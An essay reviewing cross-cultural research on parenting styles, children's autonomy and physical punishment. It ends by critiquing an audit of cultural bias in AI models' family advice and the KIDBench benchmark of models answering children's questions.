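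The World Parenting Survey used three of these styles to classify about 48,000 parents in 42 countries between October 2022 and February 2023. Nickl reports in *Authority or Leniency?*, an article for the University of Zurich, that permissive parents were most common in the Netherlands and Finland, and that authoritative parenting was widespread in Europe and the Americas. Parents in Uganda, Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and India were particularly authoritarian. The economist Ulf Zölitz, who led the work, links the gentler styles to welfare states. Parents prepare their children for the society they know, so strictness can seem like good preparation where employers reward obedience.

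A single label like "authoritarian" can describe a country badly, as it does in Indonesia. The Zurich team puts Indonesian parents among the most authoritarian, defining that style mainly by verbal and physical punishment. Yet in the World Values Survey, 54% of Indonesian adults chose independence as a goal for children, and 77% said that parents beating children is not justifiable. People may say one thing to an interviewer and do another at home. The same seems true of Swiss parents, 14% of whom told the Zurich researchers that they regularly used physical punishment, a figure Zölitz called shockingly high.

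A different objection is that the categories may be wrong for some families. Chao (1994), in *Beyond Parental Control and Authoritarian Parenting Style*, noted that researchers had often described Chinese parents in the United States as authoritarian. That style predicted poor school results among European American children, yet Chinese children were doing well at school.

Chao argued that the questionnaires did not distinguish one kind of strictness from another. The Chinese idea of training, *jiaoxun*, involves continually teaching children how to behave and holding them to a high standard. It goes with *guan*, which means both to govern and to care for. A mother who supervises every page of homework may therefore see the supervision as love, and so may her child, but a questionnaire records only the control. Chao gave immigrant Chinese and European American mothers of preschoolers the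 standard questions along with new ones about training. The Chinese mothers agreed more with the training items even after she allowed for their scores on the standard scales, so those scales had not captured all of the difference between the groups.

The training replies that researchers later added to the emotion questionnaire capture a small part of the same idea. Chao's point is a reason for a chatbot not to read strictness as coldness. If a girl writes that her mother makes her redo her homework until it is perfect, a model with Baumrind's categories in its training data might offer sympathy for having a controlling mother, when the girl may have been describing something closer to devotion. Some Chinese parents are simply harsh, as some parents are everywhere, and "training" can serve as an excuse. Chao showed that an observer can't tell from strict control alone whether a parent is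 harsh or devoted.

### An ideal parent in five words

Lin, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Parenting Culture(s)*, asked 8,357 mothers and 3,517 fathers in 37 countries to name five features of an ideal mother or father, each in one word. This open question was meant to avoid imported categories. Local researchers translated the answers into English, and software grouped countries whose parents used similar words.

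The countries fell into five zones. Parents in the Asian zone stressed responsibility, family and children, while those in the African zone stressed responsibility, respect and patience. Parents in a zone of Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries and Italy put love first and responsibility second. Parents in the other two zones stressed love and patience most. One of these zones consisted mostly of English-speaking and European Union countries, along with Russia, and the other mostly of French-speaking countries. Parents in the French-speaking zone also valued listening and being present.

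In *Must We Abandon Context and Meaning to Avoid Bias* (2023), Trommsdorff objected that a belief about parenting involves connected goals, roles and feelings, which a single word without context can't convey. She also doubted that translators could match such words across languages. If a father in Togo and a father in Finland both write "patient", they may not mean the same behaviour. She pointed out that the parents were a convenience sample, and found the idea of a "zone" unclear.

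Lin and colleagues concede part of this, saying that the meaning of a word like "loving" may vary between parents and between cultures. When they sorted the parents into five groups at random, the differences between groups disappeared, which suggests that the zones reflect real differences in the answers. But this check can't show what parents meant by the words, which was Trommsdorff's main complaint. The question also gave "caring" as an example answer, which may help explain why it was among the most common answers in one of the zones. The study is good evidence that parents in different regions choose different words, and that "loving" is not everyone's first choice, but it would be a poor basis for writing a chatbot's instructions for a region such as Africa.

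In a study published in 2004, Heidi Keller and her colleagues observed mothers and babies in Nso farming families in Cameroon and in middle-class families in Costa Rica and urban Greece. With their three-month-olds, Nso mothers relied more on body contact and physical stimulation, while Greek mothers relied more on eye contact and play with objects. When the children were about a year and a half old, the Nso toddlers were better at carrying out requests and leaving forbidden things alone. More of the Greek toddlers recognised themselves in a mirror, which psychologists take as a sign that a child sees themselves as a separate person. The Costa Rican children fell between the other two groups on both measures.

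These differences appeared long before the children could type. A comparison of three communities can't prove that early handling helped cause them, but if it did, families have already steered their children for years by the time those children use a chatbot. The study also compared farmers with city families, so we can't tell how much of the contrast between Cameroon and Greece comes from the difference between village and city life. Later work by Keller suggests that this difference matters a good deal. According to Park and colleagues, she found that educated mothers in Indian and Chinese cities wanted autonomy for their children about as much as German and American mothers did, while caring about relatedness as much as Nso mothers.

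### How much does a country reveal about a parent?

A child-facing AI may know which country a child is in, and country averages are the easiest figures to find. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) examined how much values differ between countries, using three datasets covering up to 67 countries. It measured people's own values, which are not quite the same as their goals for children. It found more agreement than disagreement between countries, with people almost everywhere rating autonomy, relatedness and competence highly. Only conformity values seemed to be shared within countries and to differ between them.

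Nationality only weakly predicts whether a person values obedience in children, even though obedience belongs with conformity and so should be the quality it predicts best. In the 24 countries that King's College London compared, differences between countries account for about 13% of the variation in who chose obedience, with each country weighted equally. The rest is between people in the same country. For independence, differences between countries account for about 11%.

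Knowing an adult's country barely helps predict whether they chose obedience. Guessing that no adult in these countries chose it would be right 74% of the time. Guessing that every adult in Egypt, Mexico and Nigeria chose it, and that no one elsewhere did, would be right 76% of the time. Country averages are still useful for describing differences between countries, such as the 55-point gap between Nigeria and Japan. But a chatbot that followed the majority in Nigeria would not reflect the choice of the 42% of adults there who left obedience out.

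Class accounts for some of the variation within countries, as the gap between graduates and people with little schooling suggests. Park and Lau also describe the work of the sociologist Annette Lareau, who observed American families at home. Middle-class parents, Black and White, filled their children's time with organised activities and disciplined them by talking with them. Working-class parents of both races talked less and gave more orders. American parents of different classes might disagree about the three imagined replies to the boy who was angry with his grandmother at least as much as Americans would disagree with people in another country.

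Generations differ too. In Britain in 2022, 64% of people born since 1996 chose independence, compared with 29% of those born before 1945. Among all adults, the share choosing obedience fell from 42% in 1990 to 12% in 2022. Younger people replacing older ones can't explain the whole drop, because people also changed their minds. Of those born between 1945 and 1965, 46% chose obedience in 1999 but only 13% did about two decades later. But Park and Lau found that, worldwide, parents born later were more likely to choose independence but no less likely to choose obedience.

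Two parents in one home may also disagree. In the East Asian and Western countries that Park and colleagues studied, mothers' odds of choosing independence were about a fifth higher than fathers'. Fathers were more likely to choose hard work and, in one survey wave, obedience.

The large surveys handle migration poorly. Lin and colleagues accepted only parents born in the country where they lived, so their zones leave out migrant families. Park and Lau mention research on immigrant families in North America, whose children often have to act independently at school and defer to their parents at home. Some of these children seem to work hard for their own success because they feel they owe it to their parents. The survey lists independence and obedience as separate options, but a girl who studies late to repay her mother's sacrifices could reasonably choose both.

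## Does the same parenting help or harm children everywhere?

The girl who studies late to repay her mother is hard to classify, partly because psychologists use "autonomy" to mean two things. One is volition, or acting on reasons and values that a person endorses. The other is independence, or deciding and acting without relying on other people. A teenager who chooses a career alone and for love of the work has both, but a child can have either without the other. Much of the dispute over whether autonomy is good for children in every culture comes from confusing the two.

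### Obeying willingly

Suppose a father tells his ten-year-old daughter to walk her little brother home from school, which means missing football twice a week. He explains that he works until six and that the road is busy. She grumbles, but agrees that her brother shouldn't cross alone, and goes. She is obeying a rule she would never have thought of herself, but she has volition because she is acting on a value she holds. If she went only because her father stops speaking to her whenever she refuses, she would be acting under pressure, even though the walk would look the same to a neighbour.

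Her cousin's parents let him decide everything. He plays football because his friends would mock him if he stopped. He is independent of his parents but has very little volition.

Kağıtçıbaşı, who expected families to stay close as they grew richer, built a theory of the self on this separation. In a 2005 article, she argued that Western psychologists had merged two scales. The agency scale runs from autonomy to heteronomy, which means following someone else's will. The interpersonal distance scale runs from separateness to relatedness. A person's place on one scale doesn't determine their place on the other. The girl who agrees to walk her brother home is close to her family and still acts on her own will, so she has what Kağıtçıbaşı called an autonomous-relational self. Kağıtçıbaşı thought this combination was the healthiest because people everywhere need both agency and connection.

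In 2007, the Belgian psychologist Bart Soenens and his colleagues drew a matching distinction between promoting volition and promoting independence. Promoting volition means helping children act on values they endorse, which may include following their parents. Promoting independence means encouraging them to think and decide without relying on their parents. A chatbot can do either. If the girl complains about missing football, it could ask what she thinks would happen to her brother without her, and whether her father might agree to swap one of the days. Or it could tell her that it's her life and she should decide for herself what to do after school. Both replies support autonomy in some sense, but only the second encourages her to leave her father out of the decision.

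### Reasons and choices

According to self-determination theory, developed by the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, everyone has a basic need for autonomy, in the sense of acting willingly. Other psychologists have doubted that children need it as much where people put duty and deference first.

Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Autonomy-Supportive and Psychologically Controlling Parenting*, tested the theory on 238 studies with 126,423 participants in 38 countries. They counted parents as supporting autonomy if they considered the child's view, offered choices suited to the child's age and gave reasons for rules. Parents who set firm limits could still meet this definition. Psychological control meant steering the child through guilt, threats or withdrawal of love.

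Autonomy support correlated with greater well-being, such as satisfaction with life, at 0.30. Psychological control correlated with more depression, anxiety and low mood, at 0.26. Parents who use guilt tend to give fewer reasons and choices, so each figure partly reflects the other behaviour. When Bradshaw and colleagues put both behaviours into one model, the figures fell only to 0.26 and 0.20, so supporting autonomy seems to involve more than avoiding guilt. If parenting causes these differences, a mother who stopped guilt-tripping her son might make him less miserable but not much happier.

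The researchers found no reliable difference in these associations between regions, or between countries that put more or less weight on individualism or on deference to authority. But they compared only regions with at least five relevant studies, which excluded Africa, South America and Oceania. The finding therefore mostly covers North America, Europe and parts of Asia. Almost half the studies came from North America and another quarter from Western Europe. Ryan is also a co-author, though the team published its data and code, so sceptics can check the work.

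Autonomy support, when defined to allow for firm rules and willing obedience, is close to promotion of volition. To study independence, researchers have to separate promoting it from promoting volition, as Pinquart and Nguyen (2026) did in *Cultural Similarities and Differences in the Association of Parental Autonomy Support*. They pooled 404 studies from 53 countries, covering 266,627 children, adolescents and students with an average age of 14. Negative numbers mean that young people had fewer problems where parents supported autonomy more.

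| What parents promote | Anxiety, depression and other internalizing problems | Aggression and other externalizing problems |
|---|---|---|
| Volition | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Independence | −0.13 | −0.07 |

These associations are small. If we again assume that both measures follow a bell curve, about 43 in 100 children in the half of families that promote volition more would have more internalizing problems than the typical child, compared with 57 in 100 in the other half. The figures for independence are 46 and 54. Differences in promotion of volition account for about 5% of the variation in internalizing problems, and differences in promotion of independence account for less than 2%.

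Results varied less by geography than the dispute over culture would suggest. For internalizing problems, about 70% of the variation was between studies in the same country, 8% was between countries, and none was between the ten world regions that Pinquart and Nguyen compared. National individualism, the usual explanation for differences between East and West, made no detectable difference either.

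Power distance, or how far people accept unequal power, including between parent and child, did make a difference, though only for independence. Pinquart and Nguyen took national scores from the psychologist Geert Hofstede's survey of about 117,000 employees in 50 countries. The link between promotion of volition and fewer internalizing problems was about as strong in hierarchical countries as elsewhere, while the link for independence was weaker there. For each point on Hofstede's index, the gap between the two correlations widened by about 0.003. The United States scores 40 and China 80, so the model predicts a gap about 0.13 wider in China, which is as large as the average association for independence. But the margin of error on that prediction runs from 0.02 to 0.24, and for externalizing problems the pattern could be due to chance.

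There are other reasons to be cautious about this result. Hofstede questioned employees, not the parents and children in these studies. In the quarter of studies from the least individualistic countries, nearly 85% of the results concerned volition, so researchers have seldom tested promotion of independence in the places where it seems most likely to fail. Parents who promote volition also tend to promote independence, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7, and Pinquart and Nguyen could classify only around 60% of the studies as mainly about one or the other.

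Still, their explanation is plausible. In a family that takes hierarchy for granted, a child may see a push towards independence as a lack of interest. In earlier research they mention, young people who distanced themselves emotionally from their parents had more symptoms later, perhaps because they had lost some support. Even a chatbot that never advises children to rebel could contribute to such distance by being easier to talk to than a tired parent.

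### When mothers choose

The best-known evidence for cultural difference is an experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 1999. They gave word puzzles to Asian American and European American children aged seven to nine in San Francisco. Some children chose the kind of puzzle and the colour of their pen. The experimenter chose for a second group, and a third group were told that their mothers had chosen.

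The European American children solved the most puzzles when they had chosen for themselves, and did much worse when anyone else had, including their mothers. The Asian American children did best when they thought their mothers had chosen, second best when they had chosen for themselves, and worst when the experimenter had. What the children did in free play afterwards followed a similar pattern, so the mothers' choices seemed to affect interest as well as effort.

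Iyengar and Lepper assigned children to the conditions at random, so their study is better evidence about cause than any correlation between parenting and anxiety. It shows that some children can engage fully in a task without making the choice themselves, but not that they can do without volition. A girl who trusts her mother's judgement may adopt her mother's choice as her own, just as the ten-year-old adopted her father's reason for the walk home. Bradshaw and colleagues make this argument, pointing out that children can willingly depend on their parents and come to share their views.

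In 2008, Xue-hua Bao and Shui-fong Lam published similar experiments with Chinese children. Having a choice mattered less to children who were close to the adult who chose for them, but feeling that they were acting willingly mattered regardless of closeness. This suggests that the two groups in San Francisco may have differed partly in how they felt about their mothers making decisions, rather than in how much they needed autonomy. But all these experiments lasted minutes and involved trivial choices, so they don't show that a 16-year-old would be happy for her mother to choose her degree or her husband.

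In a 2019 study, Abigail Marbell-Pierre and her colleagues found a comparable difference between adolescents in Ghana and the United States. According to Pinquart and Nguyen, the study found that American adolescents whose parents let them make independent choices were doing better, but Ghanaian adolescents with such parents were not. This fits the result for power distance, which is higher in Ghana. There is little other evidence from Africa on the subject, and one comparison can't show whether hierarchy, income, schooling or something else explains the difference.

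Other comparisons of a few countries have mixed results. In one, encouragement to think autonomously was more strongly linked to fewer depressive symptoms in the United States than in China, while encouragement to make decisions autonomously had a stronger link in China than in Belgium. In another, promotion of volition was linked to fewer depressive symptoms in Russia, but not reliably in the United States. Someone could argue that autonomy is Western, or that it isn't, by choosing a suitable pair of countries, so the pooled results deserve more weight than any single pair, including Ghana and the United States.

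### The same words in Shanghai and Flanders

Even if children everywhere suffer when they feel manipulated, they may not feel manipulated by the same things. Chen, Soenens and colleagues (2016), in *Where Do the Cultural Differences in Dynamics of Controlling Parenting Lie?*, showed more than 650 adolescents in Shanghai and Flanders a short description of a parent dealing with schoolwork. The parent either made the child feel guilty, applied pressure more openly, or supported the child's autonomy.

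Belgian adolescents found the guilt as controlling as the open pressure, but Chinese adolescents saw it as less controlling. "Think how hard your father works for this" may sound more like a reminder than a threat where family obligation carries moral weight. But when the Chinese adolescents did feel thwarted, they were more likely than the Belgians to respond with compulsive compliance, giving in rigidly and abandoning their own wishes. To an outsider, this could look like the willing obedience of the girl with the little brother. A chatbot told only "I did what Mum said" can't distinguish between the two without asking how the child felt.

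Parental control can also relate differently to conflict in families that share a heritage. *Perceived Social Change, Parental Control, and Family Relations* (Fung, Kim and colleagues, 2017) studied 419 primary-school children of Chinese descent and their mothers in Beijing, Hong Kong and Los Angeles. Psychological control was associated with more family conflict in Beijing and Los Angeles but not in Hong Kong, where mothers reported using it most. Yet children in Hong Kong, like those in Los Angeles, felt more accepted when their mothers supported their autonomy. A developer who concluded from the conflict result that Hong Kong children are content to be made to feel guilty would overlook this finding.

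Separating what a parent does from how the child experiences it helps reconcile universal needs with cultural differences. But if psychologists count behaviour as controlling only when the child feels controlled, the claim that control harms children everywhere means little more than that children everywhere dislike feeling pressured.

The heavy use of children's own reports makes this problem worse. More than half of the studies that Pinquart and Nguyen pooled relied entirely on children to describe both their parents and their own moods, and an unhappy child may rate both more negatively. In studies where different people reported on the parenting and the child's internalizing problems, the correlation between the two was weaker by about 0.10, which is more than half of the overall average of 0.18. Bradshaw and colleagues also found no reliable link between psychological control and distress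 when outsiders such as teachers or trained observers rated the parents. They suggest that outsiders miss subtle manipulation. That may be so, since a visitor may not know what a father's silence at dinner means, but unhappy children may also see manipulation that isn't there.

It is also unclear whether autonomy support causes children to do better. Giving reasons and choices is easier with a child who is already calm, and only about a quarter of the studies in Bradshaw's review followed people over time. Genes could produce the same correlation, because patient parents may both explain their rules and pass on an even temperament. Neither meta-analysis can rule this out. Two training programmes for parents, the Parent Check-In and the How-to Parenting Program, provide better evidence. According to Pinquart and Nguyen, they increased autonomy support and reduced children's behaviour problems.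 Both were developed in North America, so they are weaker evidence that autonomy support helps children elsewhere.

### Does harsh discipline do less harm where it is normal?

If guilt means different things in different places, a slap may too. The cultural normativeness hypothesis holds that harsh discipline harms children less where it is common and accepted. A child whose neighbours all smack their children has less reason to take a smack as rejection. *Triangulating evidence on the role of perceived versus objective experiences* explains that comparing countries can show whether the act or its meaning harms children. If physical discipline were linked to mental health problems in Sweden, which bans it, but not in Malaysia, where it is normal, its meaning would be the more likely cause.

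The idea gained support from American research in the 1990s. Kirby Deater-Deckard and his colleagues followed 585 children in Tennessee and Indiana. Teachers and classmates reported more aggressive behavior at school from European American children whose parents had used physical discipline in their first five years. There was no significant link among African American children. One explanation was that physical discipline was more common in African American families and so had a different meaning.

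Lansford, Chang and colleagues (2005), in *Physical Discipline and Children's Adjustment*, then directly tested the hypothesis that physical discipline has little association with children's problems where people see it as normal. They interviewed 336 mothers and children in China, India, Italy, Kenya, the Philippines and Thailand about how often mothers spanked or slapped, grabbed or shook, or beat up their children, and how common they thought this was among other parents.

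In all six countries, children whose mothers used more physical discipline were more aggressive and more anxious, though the link was weaker where physical discipline was more common. The norm itself may also do some harm. ASEBA's *Relations Between Corporal Punishment and Children's Problems in Six Cultures*, a summary from the publisher of the study's behaviour checklists, reports that children who thought physical discipline was most common around them rated themselves as the most aggressive.

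This study was small, with 46 to 81 families in each country, and it measured everything once. Lansford's group interviewed 1,196 children aged seven to ten and their mothers in eight countries for *Corporal punishment, maternal warmth, and child adjustment* (2014), and tracked the children's problems over three years. Overall, corporal punishment was associated with increases in anxiety and aggression, and maternal warmth with decreases. But warmth did not reliably offset the punishment. In some countries, anxiety rose among children whose mothers were both warm and physically punitive. This limits how widely Chao's point about strictness as a form of care applies. Care may change what close supervision of homework means to a child without changing what a beating means.

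A practice can also be "normal" in the sense that it is common, even if parents don't approve of it. *Corporal Punishment of Children in Nine Countries* reports that 54% of girls and 58% of boys had experienced mild corporal punishment at home in the previous month, but only 17% of parents thought it necessary for bringing up their child. A model that inferred parents' values from their behavior would misjudge many of these parents.

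### The larger test

Pinquart (2021), in *Cultural Differences in the Association of Harsh Parenting*, combined 971 studies from 76 countries, covering nearly a million parent-child pairs. Harsh parenting here includes yelling and name-calling as well as hitting. The first two columns of figures show how strongly it correlates with problems at one point in time. The third shows how well it predicts a later change in externalizing problems, which is closer to the question of whether it causes harm.

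| Region | Internalizing problems | Externalizing problems | Later change in externalizing problems | Results behind the last figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 280 |
| Western Europe | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 84 |
| East Asia | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 40 |
| South-East Asia | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.03 (could be chance) | 10 |
| South Asia | 0.24 | 0.36 | No data | 0 |
| North Africa and Arabian Peninsula | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 6 |
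| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.08 (could be chance) | 4 |

Harsh parenting was most strongly linked to externalizing problems in South Asia, where parents widely accept physical punishment. If acceptance protected children, the links should have been weakest in Africa and Asia. Pinquart also compared countries directly. In countries where people accepted physical punishment more, its link with externalizing problems at a single point in time was slightly weaker, as the hypothesis predicts. But acceptance made no detectable difference to whether harsh parenting predicted that children's problems would get worse. His measure of acceptance was crude, since it came from university students and covered only 27 countries, so he could have missed a small protective effect.

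The figures for change are much lower than the others, partly because causes run both ways. Across all the studies, harsh parenting predicted growing externalizing problems at 0.08, and externalizing problems predicted growing harshness at 0.09, so children's behavior affects parents about as much as harsh parenting affects children's behavior. If families were split at the midpoint for harshness, a figure of 0.08 would put about 53 in 100 children from the harsher half on the worse side for growth in problems, compared with 47 in 100 from the other half. Some of the children in these studies suffered terrible violence, and an average across shouting, slaps and beatings doesn't show how badly it hurt them.

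The figures for sub-Saharan Africa are nearly useless for judging change. Pinquart had only one study from the region on internalizing problems, and in it harsh parenting predicted slightly fewer problems later. More than half of the 971 studies came from the United States. Newer data fill some of the gap. Child and Family Blog's *Does Physical Punishment Impact Psychological Development?* describes an analysis in which harsh discipline by mothers was associated with worse behaviour and weaker early literacy across the African countries studied. The researchers found little support for the normativeness hypothesis.

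### Corporal punishment alone

The evidence is more one-sided on hitting than on harsh parenting in general. WHO's *Corporal punishment of children* defines corporal punishment as physical force meant to cause pain or discomfort, however light, and estimates that 1.2 billion children experience it at home each year. *Physical punishment and child outcomes* (Heilmann, Mehay and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 69 studies that followed children over time and found that physical punishment consistently predicted increases in behaviour problems and did not predict any positive outcomes.

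NYU Steinhardt's *Spanking and other physical discipline* describes a 2025 analysis by Jorge Cuartas and colleagues of nearly 200 studies covering 92 low- and middle-income countries, which were missing from older reviews. People whose parents had physically punished them fared worse on 16 of 19 outcomes, including mental health, sleep, schoolwork and later violence towards partners. The other three outcomes (cognitive skills, motor skills and child labour) showed no link to physical punishment. Most parents in many of these countries use physical punishment, so the findings are evidence against the idea that it is harmless where it is common.

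Genes may explain part of this. An irritable father may hit his son and also pass on a quick temper. Researchers can't randomly assign parents to hit their children, but they can compare identical twins, who share their genes and their home. If the twin who gets harsher treatment behaves worse, neither inheritance nor the family's poverty can explain the difference. Heilmann, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Physical punishment of children*, cite a twin study and other research designed to isolate causes, and conclude that the punishment itself does damage. Their paper is an editorial in favour of legal bans, and the twin who misbehaves more may provoke the harsher treatment. Still, the evidence against a purely genetic explanation is stronger for physical punishment than for autonomy support.

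According to *Physical discipline as a normative childhood experience in Singapore*, a minority of researchers defend a narrower claim, that mild and infrequent physical discipline could work as a back-up when a child ignores gentler measures such as time-out. The same paper notes that most studies find even spanking harmful. The minority is right that many studies count how often parents spank without recording how hard they spank or what they tried first. But defending the practice requires evidence of a benefit, and none appeared in the 69 long-term studies or the 92 poorer countries.

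A boy in a country where most parents smack their children might tell a chatbot that his father hits him and that it's normal. He may well be right that it's common, but the evidence doesn't justify telling him that it's therefore harmless. Nor does it justify telling him that it has damaged him, since average effects this small can't show what has happened to any one child.

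## Whose parenting values do current models express?

Most of the evidence on how current models handle family conflict comes from questions written for adults. The most detailed test is *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, April 2026), an audit that put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, a student is failing a degree that their parents chose and borrowed money for, and wants to leave. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while their ageing parents need help. Others involve an arranged marriage, a husband who wants his wife to give up her career, and a family that considers therapy shameful. Each ends with "What should I do?"

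The imaginary users came from ten countries. For nine of them, the models received each dilemma in three forms: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. The American version was in English and named no country. With 28 versions of each of the ten dilemmas, the three models gave 840 responses in total. The paper counts seven languages, although its list of countries includes nine languages.

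### How the audit scored advice

Two other AI models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated every response from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata averaged their ratings. The audit then compared this average with an "anchor", which is the country's mean answer to a World Values Survey question, converted to the same scale:

anchor = 1 + 4 × (country's mean − lowest possible answer) ÷ (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

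The misalignment score is the rating minus the anchor. A positive score means that the advice was more individualist than the survey answers.

In the paper's own example, a model advises an Indian wife whose husband wants her to stop working. The advice is rated 3.9 and the anchor is 2.08, so the misalignment is +1.82. But 2.08 is the average of India's five anchors. The paper's appendix gives India's anchor for this dilemma as 1.00, which would make the misalignment +2.90.

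Across all 840 responses, the average misalignment was +0.76. GPT-5.4 averaged +0.92, Claude +0.89 and Gemini +0.46. Nigeria had the largest gap, at +1.85, and India's was +0.82. Japan was the only country with a negative score, at −0.43. By topic, the gaps were largest for the wife's career and the arranged marriage, while advice on challenging a manager was slightly more deferential than its anchor. Jeripity Venkata concluded that all three models give Western-style advice to people whose societies put family first, and that their advice reflects an outdated picture of Japan as a group-minded country.

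### What the anchors measured

The anchors can't support those conclusions because, according to the World Values Survey questionnaire, the audit gives the wrong topic for four of the five survey items it lists.

| Audit's label | What the survey item asks | Dilemmas compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Confidence in the government | Leaving the degree, challenging a manager, questioning a doctor |
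| Gender | Confidence in universities | The wife's career |
| Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad | Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage |
| Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women | Eldest child moving abroad, reporting a relative |
| Religion | How important religion is in life | Therapy, missing a religious event |

The anchor values suggest that the audit used the wrong data, not just the wrong item numbers. On "divorce", Japan has the most individualist anchor possible, 5.00, and South Korea has 3.67, while Germany and the United States have 2.35 and 2.10. That ranking would be strange for acceptance of divorce but makes more sense for a question about authority, since 81% of Japanese respondents in the World Values Survey said that greater respect for authority would be a bad thing. The audit probably compared advice about arranged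 marriage with opinions about authority in general. It may also have used Indians' trust in universities to measure their views on working wives.

The conversion to a five-point scale also looks wrong. The published formula should give Japan an anchor of about 4.6 on respect for authority, not 5.00, which would require every respondent to have called such respect a bad thing. Jeripity Venkata seems to have stretched the scale so that countries near the extremes landed on 1 or 5, which would exaggerate the differences between countries.

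The table below shows the ratings and anchors separately, using averages calculated from the paper's tables. Some gaps differ by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Country | Rating of the advice | Average anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
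| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

Chinese and Japanese users got advice with nearly the same rating, yet the advice appears biased toward individualism for China and toward collectivism for Japan. The Japanese result therefore comes from the anchors, not from treating Japanese users differently. The paper also reports that the gap was largest for Nigeria and India, but Russia, China and Brazil had larger gaps than India.

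Models may still stereotype countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (September 2026) makes that general claim in its title. But the audit's Japanese figure is poor evidence for it.

The ratings don't depend on the anchors, and they are more informative. On a scale where 3 is balanced, American users got clearly individualist advice and Indian users got balanced advice, so the models did adapt. DeepSeek-V3 also rated the responses separately for personal autonomy and family orientation, and they averaged about 4.6 out of 5 for autonomy and 2.8 for family orientation. In other words, the models usually treated a family dispute as a matter of the user's own choice.

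Even this finding needs caution, because the two AI judges agreed only moderately. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.575, which means one judge's ratings account for about a third of the variation in the other's. No human raters checked the ratings, and both judges may share the leanings of the models they were rating. The judges' instructions also included the user's country, which could have influenced their ratings. That effect was probably small in at least one case, since responses to Nigerian and American users averaged 4.17 and 4.23 when both sent the same English text without naming a country.

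The wording of the dilemmas also matters. Jeripity Venkata meant them to be even-handed, but in most of them the speaker wants to break with the family's wishes. The student feels "suffocated every day", and the dilemma leaves out the views of the parents who took out the loans. A model that sympathises with the speaker will look individualist on this test. In the therapy dilemma, a doctor has already recommended treatment for a year of severe anxiety, so a model that agrees with the doctor may get a high score for individualism when it is only giving sound medical advice.

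A single scale from collectivist to individualist also treats promoting volition and promoting independence as the same thing, so the audit can't show whether the models tended to help the student work out what they value and how to stay close to their parents, or to tell them that their parents' opinion doesn't matter.

All the speakers are adults or close to it, and the models had none of the instructions that an AI tutor or toy would normally receive. Newer models have also replaced the three in the audit. The audit gives a reason to suspect that a model would side with a child against a strict parent, but it didn't test that.

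### Saying where you are from

The comparisons between languages are more reliable, because the same anchor applies to both languages and cancels out. When the user named a country, Claude's advice was 0.14 points less individualist in the local language than in English. Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist, and GPT-5.4's showed no reliable difference. Both shifts are small on a five-point scale. With three models tested, Gemini's result could easily be chance, and Claude's is borderline.

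Naming the country usually mattered more. Advice in Spanish to a Mexican user averaged 4.05 without the sentence "I am from Mexico" and 3.52 with it. Equivalent sentences lowered the Chinese average from 3.95 to 3.50 and the Nigerian average, with everything in English, from 4.17 to 3.77. Naming the country didn't always move the advice towards the family, though, and the Brazilian average rose from 4.10 to 4.27.

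Few children mention their nationality when they complain about a parent. If the audit's pattern holds for children, a child who writes in Spanish would get advice close to what an American gets, unless the product tells the model where the child lives. Hindi was the exception, with an average of 3.15 even when the user had not mentioned India.

### Questions in a child's voice

*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) presents KIDBench, the closest test to a real child's conversation, which focuses on children aged 7 to 11. The researchers wrote 500 questions based on situations that parents and teachers had described online, and put them to 13 models. Some versions of a question gave no sign of the user's age, some sounded like a child, and some came with an instruction that the user was a child. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities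 such as safety, suitable language and emotional support.

When the instructions gave the child's age, every model averaged above 3.8, much higher than the range of 2.74 to 3.31 when nothing indicated the user's age. This is another reason not to assume that a model's advice to adults shows how it would treat a child.

In a further test, Arif and colleagues told the models that the child lived in China, India, Nigeria or Pakistan, and gave the judge a set of cultural rules for each country. The judge was to mark down advice to defy parents under the rules for China, and advice to stand up to an elder under those for India. A reply telling the boy that his grandmother is wrong about crying might therefore lose points under the Indian rules. The researchers wrote the rules from public sources, including Pew, UNICEF and an online guide called the Cultural Atlas, so a high score means a model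 matched their summary of a culture.

All 13 models scored best for Nigeria, the country where Jeripity Venkata found the widest gap. The two tests used different models, different questions and very different standards. A model can score well against a short list of rules about Nigerian families and badly against a survey average, especially one about confidence in the government.

People from the same country often disagreed about which answers suited their country. Arif and colleagues trained their own model, KIDLlama, and asked three people from each country to compare its answers with those of Qwen-3.6-27B, the strongest model in their tests. Agreement between the three was 62% for China, 48% for India and 33% for Nigeria, although they all had the same written guidelines. One Nigerian rater called 64% of the pairs ties, and another called 4% ties.

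KIDBench also applies some ideas about upbringing to every country, including a "non-shaming tone" as a standard for emotional support. Many parents would agree, but the Chinese parents whom Trommsdorff described as welcoming shame might not. The benchmark otherwise allows disagreement about feelings. A child psychologist and another reviewer trained in psychology preferred KIDLlama's answers for their empathy, but suggested that it validate children less.

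Models may also refer children to their families too readily. Arif and colleagues examined 65 answers to questions in which a parent or relative might be harming the child. About a quarter told the child to go to a parent or relative without qualification, and fewer than a third clearly suggested an adult outside the situation. The questions didn't indicate the user's age, and the answers might have been better if they had. Still, a model can favour personal choice in an adult's marriage and also send a frightened child to a relative who may be harming them.

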